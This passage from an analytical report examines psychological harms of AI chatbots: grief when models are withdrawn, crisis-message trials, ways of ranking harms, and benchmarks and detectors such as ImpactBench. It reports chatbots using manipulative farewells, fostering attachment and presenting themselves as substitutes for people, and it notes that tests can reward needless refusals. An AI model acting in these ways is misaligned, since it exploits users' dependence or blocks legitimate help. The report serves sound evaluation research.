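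Keeping a model available may also deepen dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot increased people's attachment to it, so postponing a withdrawal could make the eventual loss more painful. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) similarly warns about continued use. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) raises the possibility that users become so attached that a company can no longer change a model, even for good reasons.

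Some people treat users' protests over a model's withdrawal as evidence of danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. Some users may protest for that reason, but people also defend products that serve them well.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s shows how hard it can be to decide whether to restrict access. The company announced the ban in October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure after a 14-year-old user's suicide. Do and colleagues cite research in which some users found the loss of access highly distressing. The ban may have protected other teenagers, but they would be much harder to identify because people don't post about crises they avoided.

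False alarms alone are a poor argument against crisis messages, because saving one person's life justifies annoying seven others. The argument is much stronger if the messages also drive away the person who is in danger.

### What comparison would settle it?

Researchers couldn't ethically withhold crisis information from suicidal users, but they could randomly assign flagged users to one of two responses that clinicians consider acceptable. In one, the chatbot would give the crisis number and end the conversation. In the other, it would give the number just as quickly, then continue the conversation to help the user contact someone. Researchers would then ask everyone, including users who left at once, about their distress the next day and any suicidal thoughts or self-harm over the following three months.

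They could also ask who had contacted a helpline, a doctor or a friend. If 5% of one group and 7% of the other did so, a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large provider easily flags that many people. The trial would still leave some doubt about deaths, which would be too rare to compare.

To study the effects of withdrawing a model, a company could retire it for a random half of its users three months before the rest. Surveying both groups on the same dates, until six months after the second group lost access, would show whether early distress fades and whether those who kept the model longer became more dependent on it. Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial doesn't answer these questions because its participants had agreed to a short break and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

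### Gentler endings

Ni and Yang propose a gradual handover, which they present as a design to be tested. The chatbot would explain its safety rules before any crisis arose. If a rule later applied, the chatbot would acknowledge the user's distress, explain the limit in plain words and offer at least two options, such as a breathing exercise, a message to someone the user trusts or a call to a helpline. It would then help with whichever the user chose. These steps could delay help for someone in immediate danger, who needs the helpline number in the first reply. The script also ends by inviting the user to come back and continue, which could encourage the dependence that other safeguards try to prevent.

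*From Reliance to Overreliance* suggests intervening gradually, in response to recurring patterns rather than a single worrying message. This approach suits dependence better than suicide risk, where one message may be the only warning.

Kelly, Moore and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026) covers withdrawn models and distinguishes changes that companies announce from those they make silently. A company may spend months planning an update that keeps a chatbot running but alters its personality, and still surprise its users. Kelly and colleagues recommend tapering access where possible, holding a closing conversation to review what the user has learned, and referring high-risk users to human services early. They think continued access may be better than even a well-planned ending. Their framework draws on research about how therapy ends, and nobody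 has tested it on chatbot users.

Advance notice has some experimental support. Do and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were more attached. *The GPT-4o Shock* proposes gradual rollouts and a short period in which the old and new models are both available. Such measures are still uncommon. In 20 of Do and colleagues' 30 cases, the company gave no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help such as a chat export or temporary access to the old version. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists "vulnerability to product sunsetting" as a harmful trait and notes that companies face few requirements to plan for it.

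*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examined online communities and found that users who ended their relationship with a chatbot themselves showed more closure. Those who thought a change could be reversed tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. OpenAI relieved many users when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025, but this may also have encouraged them to believe that a later withdrawal could be reversed too.

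Chat exports involve a similar trade-off. They let users keep their memories, but also let them rebuild the same companion elsewhere, as many Soulmate users did. That may be a kindness if the company ran out of money, but it could defeat the purpose if the company withdrew the companion for encouraging delusions.

### Evidence level

Because Do and colleagues used control forums, the claim that distressed language increases in companion forums after a disruption just reaches level 2. The claim that losing a companion causes lasting psychological harm is at level 3. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) found 14 studies of such losses, half of them qualitative and none a randomised trial, and concluded only that the losses "may be linked" to effects like those of a break-up.

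Distress from refusals and crisis messages is also at level 3, but far fewer accounts support it. The claim that these messages discourage people from seeking help is at level 4. The opposing claim, that interrupting a conversation prevents something worse, is also at level 4 because no study here compares outcomes for similar people when a chatbot stops and when it continues.

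## Ranking the harms

A test that follows one simulated user through thirty conversations costs far more than a test of single replies, so developers can't add every missing harm at once. To choose which to add first, they have to compare harms as different as a Replika user's grief, a student learning less algebra and a patient refusing his medication.

Existing rankings of AI risks are little help in ranking psychological harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, during which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The risks they rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. The top level of the severity scale starts at a million deaths or $100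 billion in losses, and the level below it starts at about 100 deaths. A chatbot that contributed to 200 suicides would therefore get the same rating for physical harm as one that contributed to 200,000.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | What reviewers estimate |
|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the harm is for one person, including how long it lasts |
| Frequency | What share of the people exposed come to harm |
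| Number exposed | How many people encounter the behaviour or circumstance |
| Reversibility | Whether delay would make the damage harder to repair |
| Added risk | How much more often the harm happens with AI than without it |
| Ability to act | Whether a developer, regulator or anyone else could reduce it |

It is easy to forget to separate added risk from the risk people already face. Suppose 5% of people lose a close friend in an ordinary year, and 5.2% of chatbot users do. Among a million users, 52,000 would lose a close friend, but chatbots would account for only 2,000 of those losses. *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024), from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards, uses a similar idea. It defines a "risk differential" as the gap between the risk from a faulty product and the risk from the same product if it met the rules.

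Whether a harm can be reversed mostly affects how urgently it needs attention. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, a United Nations principle for businesses, asks companies to start with the harms that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which covers how the European Commission may add uses to its list of high-risk AI, does not count any harm to health as easily reversible. That is a cautious rule for a law, but it would put a month of bad sleep in the same class as a permanent injury. The article also asks the Commission to consider a system's benefits, and reviewers need to do the same before they recommend restrictions.

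Whether somebody can act on a harm should only decide between harms of similar rank. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) criticises an engineering method that gives a hazard a lower priority number if it is easy to detect, since detection doesn't make the hazard smaller. But when two harms rank about equally, it makes sense to start with the one somebody can fix. A company can switch off a chatbot's manipulative farewells within days, whereas no improvement in the chatbot's replies would give an illustrator back her sense of purpose.

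Criteria designed for catastrophes can exclude everyday harms. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria suit biological weapons. Applied to everyday use, the requirement that a harm be measurable would exclude anything nobody has learned to test for. Daniel, the invented user, is losing friends slowly and might still repair the loss, so his harm would be excluded because it is neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

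Evidence level belongs in a separate column, so that readers don't mistake a little-studied harm for a mild one. OPSS similarly asks assessors to consider uncertainty after they determine the level of risk.

### Estimating exposure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. A failure rate doesn't show how often the situation comes up in real use. To estimate that, they propose

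E = N × f × π × q,

where *E* is the number of conversations a month about a given problem with a given model. *N* is the number of people who seek help from AI, *f* is how many conversations each has in a month, *π* is the model's share, and *q* is how frequent the problem is.

They tried the formula on American adolescents with mental health problems. Three chatbots replied to scenarios in which a teenager disclosed a problem openly, hinted at it, put it into a role-play or revealed it over several messages. A language model graded the replies on five counselling skills, such as building an alliance with the teenager. Multiplying *E* by the share of replies graded below "Good" gives a number of inadequate replies. Yu and colleagues also calculated a "burden", which takes severity into account:

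B = E × average of (severity × shortfall in skill).

Experts set the severity weights by converting the four action levels of a clinical scale for young people to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The table gives the results for suicide attempts that caused injury. Its last column is derived from the published figures.

| Model | Share | Replies below "Good" | Inadequate replies a month | Burden a month | Burden per 1,000 conversations |
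|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 | About 43 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23% (printed as 10%, which doesn't fit the counts) | 9.7% | 14,000 | 7,700 | About 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 | About 65 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has about 14 times the total burden of Claude Sonnet 5, but only because about 20 times as many teenagers use ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 5 has the higher burden per conversation. A regulator with time to inspect only one company would look at the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the per-conversation figure. That figure may not be reliable enough to guide that choice, since the grader agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of 30 sampled replies.

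Most of the other inputs are assumptions or stand-ins:

- **People seeking help (*N*).** Yu and colleagues use 5.4 million "teens". The figure comes from McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, who surveyed people aged 12 to 21 and asked whether they had ever sought such advice. By the survey's own percentages, about 3.4 million of the 5.4 million were 18 or older.
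- **Conversations per month (*f*).** This is assumed.
- **The model's share (*π*).** Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports the underlying Pew figures, which are the percentages of teenagers who have used each chatbot. Many use several, so the figures for six chatbots add up to 128%. They are not shares of conversations.
- **The problem's frequency (*q*).** This comes from a survey of how many high-school students have the problem. A student who has attempted suicide may tell a chatbot about it every night or never.

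These inputs can also change quickly. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the survey with slightly different wording in November 2025, and the estimate rose from 5.4 million to 8.2 million. But the share of those users who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so about 3.5 million people did so both times. Anyone who updated *N* but not *f* would report a 50% rise in exposure, even though the number of regular users had hardly changed.

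Errors in *N*, *f* and *q* scale every row of the table equally, so they can't change the order of the three models, but errors in *π* can. If reviewers compare different problems instead, they should first check *q* and the severity weights, because errors in either can change the order.

Yu and colleagues state that the burden does not estimate how many people are harmed. The formula also counts conversations, which works when a single reply can do the harm, such as a bad reply to a suicidal teenager. For a harm that builds up over months, reviewers should count people instead, because otherwise one man's 400 messages will look like 400 small exposures.

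### When one number reverses the order

The simplest score for a harm is its frequency multiplied by its severity. Suppose chatbots cause a psychiatric crisis in 1 user in 10,000, with a severity of 100, and a lasting strain on a friendship in 1 user in 20, with a severity of 0.5. The scores per user are

crisis: 1/10,000 × 100 = 0.01

strained friendship: 1/20 × 0.5 = 0.025.

The strained friendship ranks higher than the crisis. If reviewers cut its severity to 0.1, its score falls to 0.005 and the crisis ranks higher, although nothing has changed for users. Strained friendships are 500 times as common as crises in this example, so the order depends on whether 500 strained friendships are worse than one crisis, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

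Ranges make the disagreement visible. If the crisis rate lies between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 3,000, and the severity of a strained friendship between 0.1 and 0.5, the crisis scores between 0.003 and 0.033 and the friendship between 0.005 and 0.025. In repeated random draws from these ranges, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the friendship would score higher about 53% of the time. The two harms belong in the same band, because ranking one above the other would imply false precision.

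A sensitivity check varies one estimate at a time across its range to see whether the ranking changes. If a harm stays near the top throughout, testers can start on it even though the data are poor. If its position depends on one estimate, researchers know to measure that estimate next.

The choice of scale can matter as much as any estimate. On Yu and colleagues' scale, the gravest problem counts only ten times as much as the mildest problem with a nonzero weight. With those weights, the strained friendship would outscore the crisis by 50 to 1. The scale is too narrow for a list that runs from strained friendships to suicide, though it may work well for comparing serious clinical problems.

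Some people hold that no number of strained friendships can outweigh a death. Reviewers who agree can keep a separate list of potentially fatal harms and reserve part of the testing budget for it. They would still need to set a minimum probability for that list, or a one-in-a-billion risk of death would take priority over every nonfatal harm that ordinary users experience.

Frequency alone cannot replace a score. Yu and colleagues combined the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with the mix of requests in a large set of real conversations. They estimated that the model would comply with requests for sexual content about 1,000 times as often as with requests involving self-harm. But most adults who ask for sexual content are presumably not harmed by it.

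### Faults of risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that plots severity against likelihood, each usually rated from 1 to 5. The crisis might get 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood, while the strained friendship might get 1 for severity and 5 for likelihood. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for both, whatever their real frequencies.

The ratings only put things in order, like places in a race, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. Krisper describes 24 problems with matrices, including this one. Another is that very different risks can end up in the same box. Matrices can even reverse the true order of two risks. In an example that Krisper takes from the risk analyst Anthony Cox, one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. A military risk matrix gives the weekly leak the higher rating, but the small leaks add up to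 52.5 pounds a week. A matrix could similarly underrate the harm from a chatbot that nudges someone slightly every night.

Talbot quotes Cox's conclusion that typical risk matrices can correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes another fault called "centering bias", in which people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so their ratings cluster towards the middle.

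Krisper would replace risk matrices with numerical estimates that have probabilities attached, while Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them. Nobody knows how often most psychological harms occur, so full numerical estimates would often be guesses. Broad bands with stated ranges are a workable compromise. *AI Harmonics* (2025) avoids the false arithmetic by using only the order of severity, but an order can't show whether one crisis is worse than 500 strained friendships.

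### Who decides how severe a harm is?

Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Most of the other 22 rely on the judgement of their developers or a language model, or give no reason.

Clinicians know how an illness usually develops and who recovers, but they mainly see people who seek treatment. People with lived experience know how a harm affects daily life, but those who volunteer to rate harms may have had unusually bad experiences. A clinician might rate a misdirected crisis message as trivial, while someone who felt foolish and alienated after getting one might not. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups' ratings of chatbot harms.

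Members of the public have less of either kind of knowledge, but they have a claim to decide the trade-offs between harms because they are the ones exposed. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares illnesses worldwide, derives its severity weights by describing two people to members of the public and asking which is healthier. Reviewers could similarly ask the public whether a strained friendship or a lost job is worse.

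AI experts are a poor substitute for any of the three groups. Saeri and colleagues' panel was well placed to judge what AI might soon be able to do, but that knowledge doesn't qualify anyone to judge how much losing a friendship matters.

Averaging everyone's ratings would hide differences between groups. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did. If clinicians give a harm 10 and former patients give it 40, its severity range should run from 10 to 40, with a note of which group gave each rating.

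### Children and people with mental illness

A ranking based on all users can hide a danger to a small group. Suppose a behaviour seriously harms 1 in 100 users with a psychotic disorder and 1 in 100,000 others. If 0.5% of users have such a disorder, the overall rate is about 1 in 17,000, which looks rare.

Reviewers could correct for this by ranking harms separately for each group, which is clearer than giving harms to vulnerable people extra weight, say double. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and the extra weight may count vulnerability twice, because frequency or severity estimates are often already higher for children and people with mental illness. Separate rankings would show the 1 in 100 directly. They would also let a harm such as learning less at school rank high for children without taking up the time of people who test office software.

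Ranking harms separately for each group requires more data, and the groups overlap, since a depressed fifteen-year-old, for example, belongs to two of them. Reviewers can limit the work by ranking separately only where they expect a large difference, then giving each harm the highest priority it gets in any group. Some reviewers will still want to give extra weight to harms to children because they think children can't properly consent to a risk. This is a reasonable moral view, but those reviewers should publish the multiplier they use and also show the ranking without it.

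### A provisional ranking

In the table below, a slight harm lasts weeks, and most people recover from it unaided. A serious harm involves a loss such as a job, a relationship or a year of learning. A grave harm leads to a hospital stay, permanent damage or death. The severity ranges are judgements, and clinicians or patients may want to change them.

A harm is ranked "now" if it can be serious or may reach very many people, and if testers can already recognise the behaviour in a transcript. Some rankings depend on a single unknown. Emotional overreliance would move up to "now" if a good survey found that even 1 user in 1,000 had lost a job or a relationship because of it. Flattering advice would move down if follow-up studies found that people rarely act on it.

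| Harm | Evidence level | Severity | Frequency, where known | Priority and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm that a chatbot encourages or plays down | 3 | Grave | Unknown; 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Now: death is irreversible, and short tests miss failures late in a conversation |
| Delusions that a chatbot makes worse | 3 | Serious to grave | 28 recorded cases among 215,712 mental health patients at one US centre | Now: tests already exist, and models differ widely |
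| Bad decisions and damaged relationships after flattering advice | 1 for greater certainty, 3 for lasting damage | Slight to serious | Severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations | Now: a great many people ask for advice, and users don't notice the problem |
| Manipulation when users try to leave | 1 for longer conversations, 3 for lasting harm | Slight to serious | 13.5% to 59% of test farewells on five apps; resulting harm unknown | Now: cheap to test and easy to fix |
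| Emotional overreliance | 3 | Slight to serious | Unknown | Next: the clearest signs appear only over many conversations |
| Withdrawal from friends and family | 1 for slightly more loneliness, 3 for isolation | Slight to serious | Unknown | Next: few taxonomies name it, but a test must span weeks of simulated use |
| Distress from refusals and safety messages | 3 | Slight to serious; grave if people stop seeking help (level 4) | Unknown | Next: tests for self-harm can reward needless refusals, so testers need a check on them |
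| Loss of a companion or a familiar model | 2 for distressed language, 3 for lasting harm | Slight to serious, possibly grave | Unknown | Next: companies can give notice, but this calls for incident records, not test prompts |
| Learning less at school | 1 just after use, 2 over months or years | Slight to serious | Unknown; more than half of US teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork | Next for adults' products, now for children's: the evidence is fairly strong, and tutoring designs can help |
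| Compulsive reassurance seeking | 3 | Slight to serious | A handful of described patients | Study first: the same replies help most people who ask |
| Lost skills or critical thinking in adults | 3 | Slight to serious | Unknown | Study first: practice may restore the skills |
| Harm to people who never used the chatbot | 3 | Slight to serious | Unknown | Study first: researchers have yet to survey them |
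| Lost sense of purpose | 3 | Slight to serious | Unknown | Not yet: better replies would not prevent it |
| Estrangement from one's own feelings | 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet: nobody has agreed what would count as a case |
| Inflated self-image | 4 | Slight | Unknown; no significant effect in a three-week trial | Not yet: probably mild, if it happens at all |

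## Writing and testing the new categories

Two people who both rank emotional overreliance highly may still disagree about whether a particular conversation shows it. A company can't score a chatbot on a category that its testers interpret differently. Each harm near the top of the ranking therefore needs a written entry, and people need to test it on real cases before relying on it.

### The parts of an entry

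| Part | What it should settle |
|---|---|
| Name | What to call the harm, without implying a diagnosis |
| Definition | What must be true for a case to count |
| AI behaviours | What a tester can look for in the chatbot's replies |
| Impacts | What must have happened to the person before anyone records a harm |
| Contexts | Which circumstances make the impact more likely |
| Exclusions | Which similar-looking cases don't count |
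| Borderline example | How to decide a case that careful people might dispute |
| Evidence level | How well researchers have shown the harm, from 1 to 4 |
| Date | When reviewers wrote the entry and when they will check it again |
| Removal finding | Which result would lead reviewers to delete the entry |

The exclusions and the removal finding are easy to leave out. A category tends to expand until it covers ordinary behaviour if it has no exclusions. Reviewers may also keep an entry out of habit when it has no removal finding, because they can always argue that the next study might support it.

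### A full entry for emotional overreliance

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Emotional overreliance |
| Definition | Emotional reliance on an AI that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy |
| AI behaviours | Presents itself as a substitute for people; says it needs the user to stay; repeatedly makes personal decisions for the user without handing them back; never mentions an obvious pattern of repeated requests |
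| Impacts | At least one of these for a month or more: the person has tried to cut down and failed, and is losing sleep, work or money; has lost contact with people who were available; no longer makes personal decisions they used to make alone |
| Contexts | Bereavement, a break-up or isolation; depression or anxiety; being under 18; a product that remembers past conversations; early signs in the user's messages, such as "only you understand me" |
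| Exclusions | Long hours; sharing private matters; affection for the AI; feeling less lonely; having nobody else to talk to; agreed role-play; being unable to do a work task without AI; grief over a withdrawn model |
| Borderline example | A widower talks to a chatbot every evening and has stopped going to his bereavement group. If he stopped because the bus no longer runs, this doesn't count. If he could still get there but now confides only in the chatbot, it does |
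| Evidence level | 3 |
| Date | Written December 2026; review due December 2027 |
| Removal finding | A year-long study, large enough to detect a doubling of serious losses, finds no difference between regular users who show compulsion or exclusivity and similar users who don't |

The one-month minimum is a judgement, and other reviewers might reasonably choose two weeks or three months. The early signs are listed as contexts because they are neither something the chatbot did nor a loss the person has suffered.

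The entry also needs to exclude adverse states that came from somewhere else and that the user only mentioned to the AI, as the coders in *From Reliance to Overreliance* did. If a student tells a chatbot that she hasn't been able to sleep since her father died, her sleeplessness counts as context rather than harm, unless the conversations themselves keep her awake.

The student from the earlier invented cases, who no longer decides for herself whether she may be upset with her boyfriend, fits the entry once this has lasted a month. Daniel, also invented, fits only if he or a friend confirms that he has turned away from his friends and now takes his troubles to the chatbot instead.

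### Adding the entry to an existing taxonomy

Reviewers should start by comparing each part of the entry with the existing taxonomy. OpenAI already tests for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence, so new tests for most of the listed behaviours would be duplicates. It would mainly need to add a test that spans several conversations and a way to record impacts. KORA's category of parasocial attachment matches one of the behaviours but none of the impacts. In MIT's incident tracker, the entry could become a subcategory of "psychological harm".

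A case can have two labels. Daniel's, for example, might be labeled both emotional overreliance and withdrawal from friends. Reviewers subtract the overlap when they total the incidents, so that no case is counted twice. If six incidents involve overreliance, five involve withdrawal and two involve both, the total is 6 + 5 − 2 = 9.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a large new test of how chatbots treat their users, has this kind of overlap. It has 809 measures of chatbot behaviour in psychological, physical and social areas, but some belong to more than one area, so the counts for the three areas add up to 894. The researchers calculate each area's score from its unique measures instead of averaging its overlapping subareas.

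If a taxonomy allows only one label per case, reviewers need a rule for choosing it. One simple rule is to file the case under the most serious confirmed loss, which for Daniel would be the loss of his friends.

### Measuring whether raters agree

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent people assign the same category to the same case, corrected for chance. Without this correction, the percentage can be high even when a definition works badly.

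Suppose two raters read 100 conversations and each flags ten for emotional overreliance, with only five in common. They agree on 90 of the 100, but 85 of those are conversations that neither flagged. Of the 15 that at least one rater flagged, they agree on only five.

To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, reviewers first need the number of disagreements expected by chance. The two raters gave 20 yeses and 180 noes in total. If someone shuffled these 200 answers and dealt them out again in pairs, about 18.1 of the 100 pairs would not match. The raters actually disagreed ten times, so

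α = 1 − 10/18.1 = 0.45.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. A definition with 90% raw agreement can still fail that standard. Cohen's kappa, another common measure, makes a similar correction for chance agreement between two raters. Alpha also works with more raters, missing ratings and ordered scales such as severity.

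Alpha is unstable when few cases are positive. If the two raters had agreed on six positive conversations instead of five, it would have risen to 0.56. A trial of a new definition should therefore include dozens of likely cases, which a random sample of everyday chats would rarely contain.

Many AI evaluations don't correct agreement rates for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of Ouyang and colleagues, whose 40 contractors agreed 72% to 77% of the time when ranking AI replies. It also describes a comparison by Gurram in which two people agreed closely (a kappa of 0.835), but an AI model that graded the same material reached only 0.567. Good agreement between people therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can apply the definition.

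A single average can also hide a bad category. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models judged replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the model and the criterion.

### Redefine, split or drop

When raters disagree, they should read the disputed cases together before anyone changes the definition, because the remedy depends on the cause.

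Sometimes a category's wording is unclear, and reviewers can redefine it. In the Microsoft study of risk factors, Akpinar and colleagues looked for replies in which a chatbot claims to have a body. A model judge flagged 26.7% of replies from Replika companions. About three-quarters of the flagged replies narrated actions between asterisks, a common convention in role-play. The definition has to specify whether such narration counts as a claim to have a body, and one sentence in the exclusions could do so.

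In other cases, raters agree about one part of a category but not another. For example, they may nearly always recognise a failed attempt to stop using a chatbot but rarely agree on exclusivity. Reviewers can then split the category and score the two parts separately.

If alpha is still below 0.667 after two rewrites, the category should be dropped from scored tests. The harm may still be real, and if it is serious, it should stay in incident records, where a person can examine each case.

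Better wording can't resolve every disagreement between raters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated instructions, but their agreement on the eight rating scales ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295, where 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable value. On one scale, a second measure of agreement, alpha, was −0.203, which means they disagreed more than they would have by chance. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

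In interviews, each of the three psychiatrists described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. Averaging their ratings could produce a score that represents none of these views. Jafari and colleagues recommend preserving such disagreement. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, but the study shows that qualified people can disagree for good reasons.

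One option is to separate factual questions from judgements. Raters can probably agree on whether a reply included a crisis number or a question about immediate danger. A company or regulator can openly decide, as a matter of policy, whether the AI should have continued the conversation, and then write that decision into the definition.

Psychiatrists also disagree when they meet patients in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual DSM-5 in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. It would be unrealistic to expect near-perfect agreement from people who see only a transcript.

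### Microsoft's detectors for eight behaviours

Once people can apply a definition, developers may want software to apply it to millions of replies. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (November 2026) is the most detailed attempt at this so far. Akpinar and colleagues defined eight behaviours, specifying what each definition excludes, and finalised the definitions before building any detectors.

| Behaviour | Counts | Does not count |
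|---|---|---|
| Claims consciousness | Says it wants to keep existing | Summarises the debate about AI consciousness |
| Claims human experience | Recalls its childhood | Tells a clearly framed illustrative story |
| Claims a body | Says it is sitting beside the user | Describes the hardware it runs on |
| Claims emotions | Says it misses the user | Says it is happy to help |
| Reinforces attachment | Asks the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offers to continue later |
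| Encourages replacing people | Says the user is better off with AI than with friends | Says AI can complement other support |
| Promises unconditional agreement | Says it will always back the user up | Respects one particular decision |
| Encourages privacy violations | Explains how to track someone secretly | Gives advice on the user's own accounts |

The researchers used language models to write messages likely to provoke these behaviours and collected 47,062 replies, mainly from three commercial models. Another model judged each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority judgement became the label. Only 2.7% of the labels were positive.

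The best detector works in two steps. First, a classifier that needs little compute converts a reply into numbers that represent its meaning and uses them to estimate how likely each behaviour is. The researchers set its threshold low enough to catch at least 90% of true cases in the development data. A model judge, which needs more compute, then checks only the flagged replies. In a sample of ordinary conversations, this cut calls to the judge by about 97%.

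On replies that a person had labelled, the two-step detector's precision averaged 0.86 and its recall 0.76:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all true cases.

About one flag in seven was wrong, and the detector missed about a quarter of the true cases. Every system did worst on claims to have emotions. The test replies contained far more of these behaviours than everyday chats do, so precision would probably be lower in normal use.

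One person provided all the human labels and agreed with the model's labels 92.4% of the time. Measuring agreement between human raters would require at least one more. The detectors may have learned one reader's interpretation, and having a second or third person label a few hundred replies would show whether others share it.

Some results from ordinary chats also need checking. The two-step detector flagged 1.5% of replies, while the judge alone flagged 0.4%. The two-step detector can only flag replies that its judge also flags, so its rate shouldn't be higher unless the judge's answers varied a lot between runs.

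Akpinar and colleagues then studied 705 conversations from users who had experienced delusions. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same. This supports looking for patterns over time. But some of the clustering would appear even if each reply were independent of the last, because some users' chatbots reinforced attachment much more often than others'.

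### ImpactBench and its uneven agreement

ImpactBench measures good behaviours as well as bad ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything can't get a perfect score. Such a chatbot would avoid flattery and pet names but fail measures such as offering emotional support or asking guiding questions.

For each of the 809 measures, a model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. Another model played the user for up to six exchanges with each of ten chatbots:

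809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

A model judge then decided whether the behaviour was present. In the psychological area, the chatbots showed the good behaviours in 68.8% of conversations and avoided the bad ones in 44.6%.

The gap between these figures is hard to interpret because a good behaviour may need to appear only once in a conversation, while a bad one must never appear. If a chatbot showed a bad behaviour in one reply in eight, at random, it would avoid it in (7/8)⁶, or 45%, of six-reply conversations. If it showed a good behaviour in one reply in six, it would succeed in 1 − (5/6)⁶, or 67%. The gap could therefore arise even if good and bad behaviours were about equally common in individual replies. ImpactBench has rules for conflicting evidence, which may reduce this problem for some measures.

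Results for single measures depend on few conversations. Chatbots avoided asking for further engagement in 1.7% of cases, which is one conversation in 60. The definition of such a request may explain this low figure as much as the chatbots' behavior does. Akpinar and colleagues would not count a neutral offer to continue later, and nearly every polite assistant could fail under a broader definition that did.

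Other failures are clearer. A simulated user complained that their sister had responded to their stress with unwanted advice. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user pressed it, it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". The definition of emotional overreliance could include this as an example of a chatbot presenting itself as a substitute for people.

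In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, 19 outside experts checked a sample of conversations on 18 measures. Their majority verdict matched the model judge's 83.3% of the time (kappa 0.667). But the "majority" was often very small, because the experts gave 297 ratings at nine conversations per measure, an average of fewer than two experts for each measure. They also agreed much less with each other. Alphas for individual measures ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, all below Krippendorff's lower threshold. The experts thought the examples adequate in only 60.6% of assessments.

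Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, although it was also one of the ten chatbots under test. Luna and its sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, ranked highest. They may have behaved best, but a second judge from another company would help to rule out bias in their favour.

MIT Media Lab warns that the scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. In a sample that the project's own experts reviewed, 71% of the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot. The 44.6% figure therefore does not mean chatbots behave badly in more than half of everyday conversations.

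### Testing the role a chatbot plays

A chatbot can contribute to the same harm in different ways. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, test chatbots that act as counsellors. They combine the four roles from Zhang and colleagues' Replika study (perpetrator, instigator, facilitator and enabler) with seven harms:

- toxic language
- false statements
- gaslighting
- encouraging dependency
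- blaming the client
- treating normal feelings as a disorder
- dismissing the client's concerns

This gives 28 combinations. For dependency, an AI counsellor is a perpetrator if it tells a client she can't cope without it, and an enabler if she says so herself and it doesn't challenge her.

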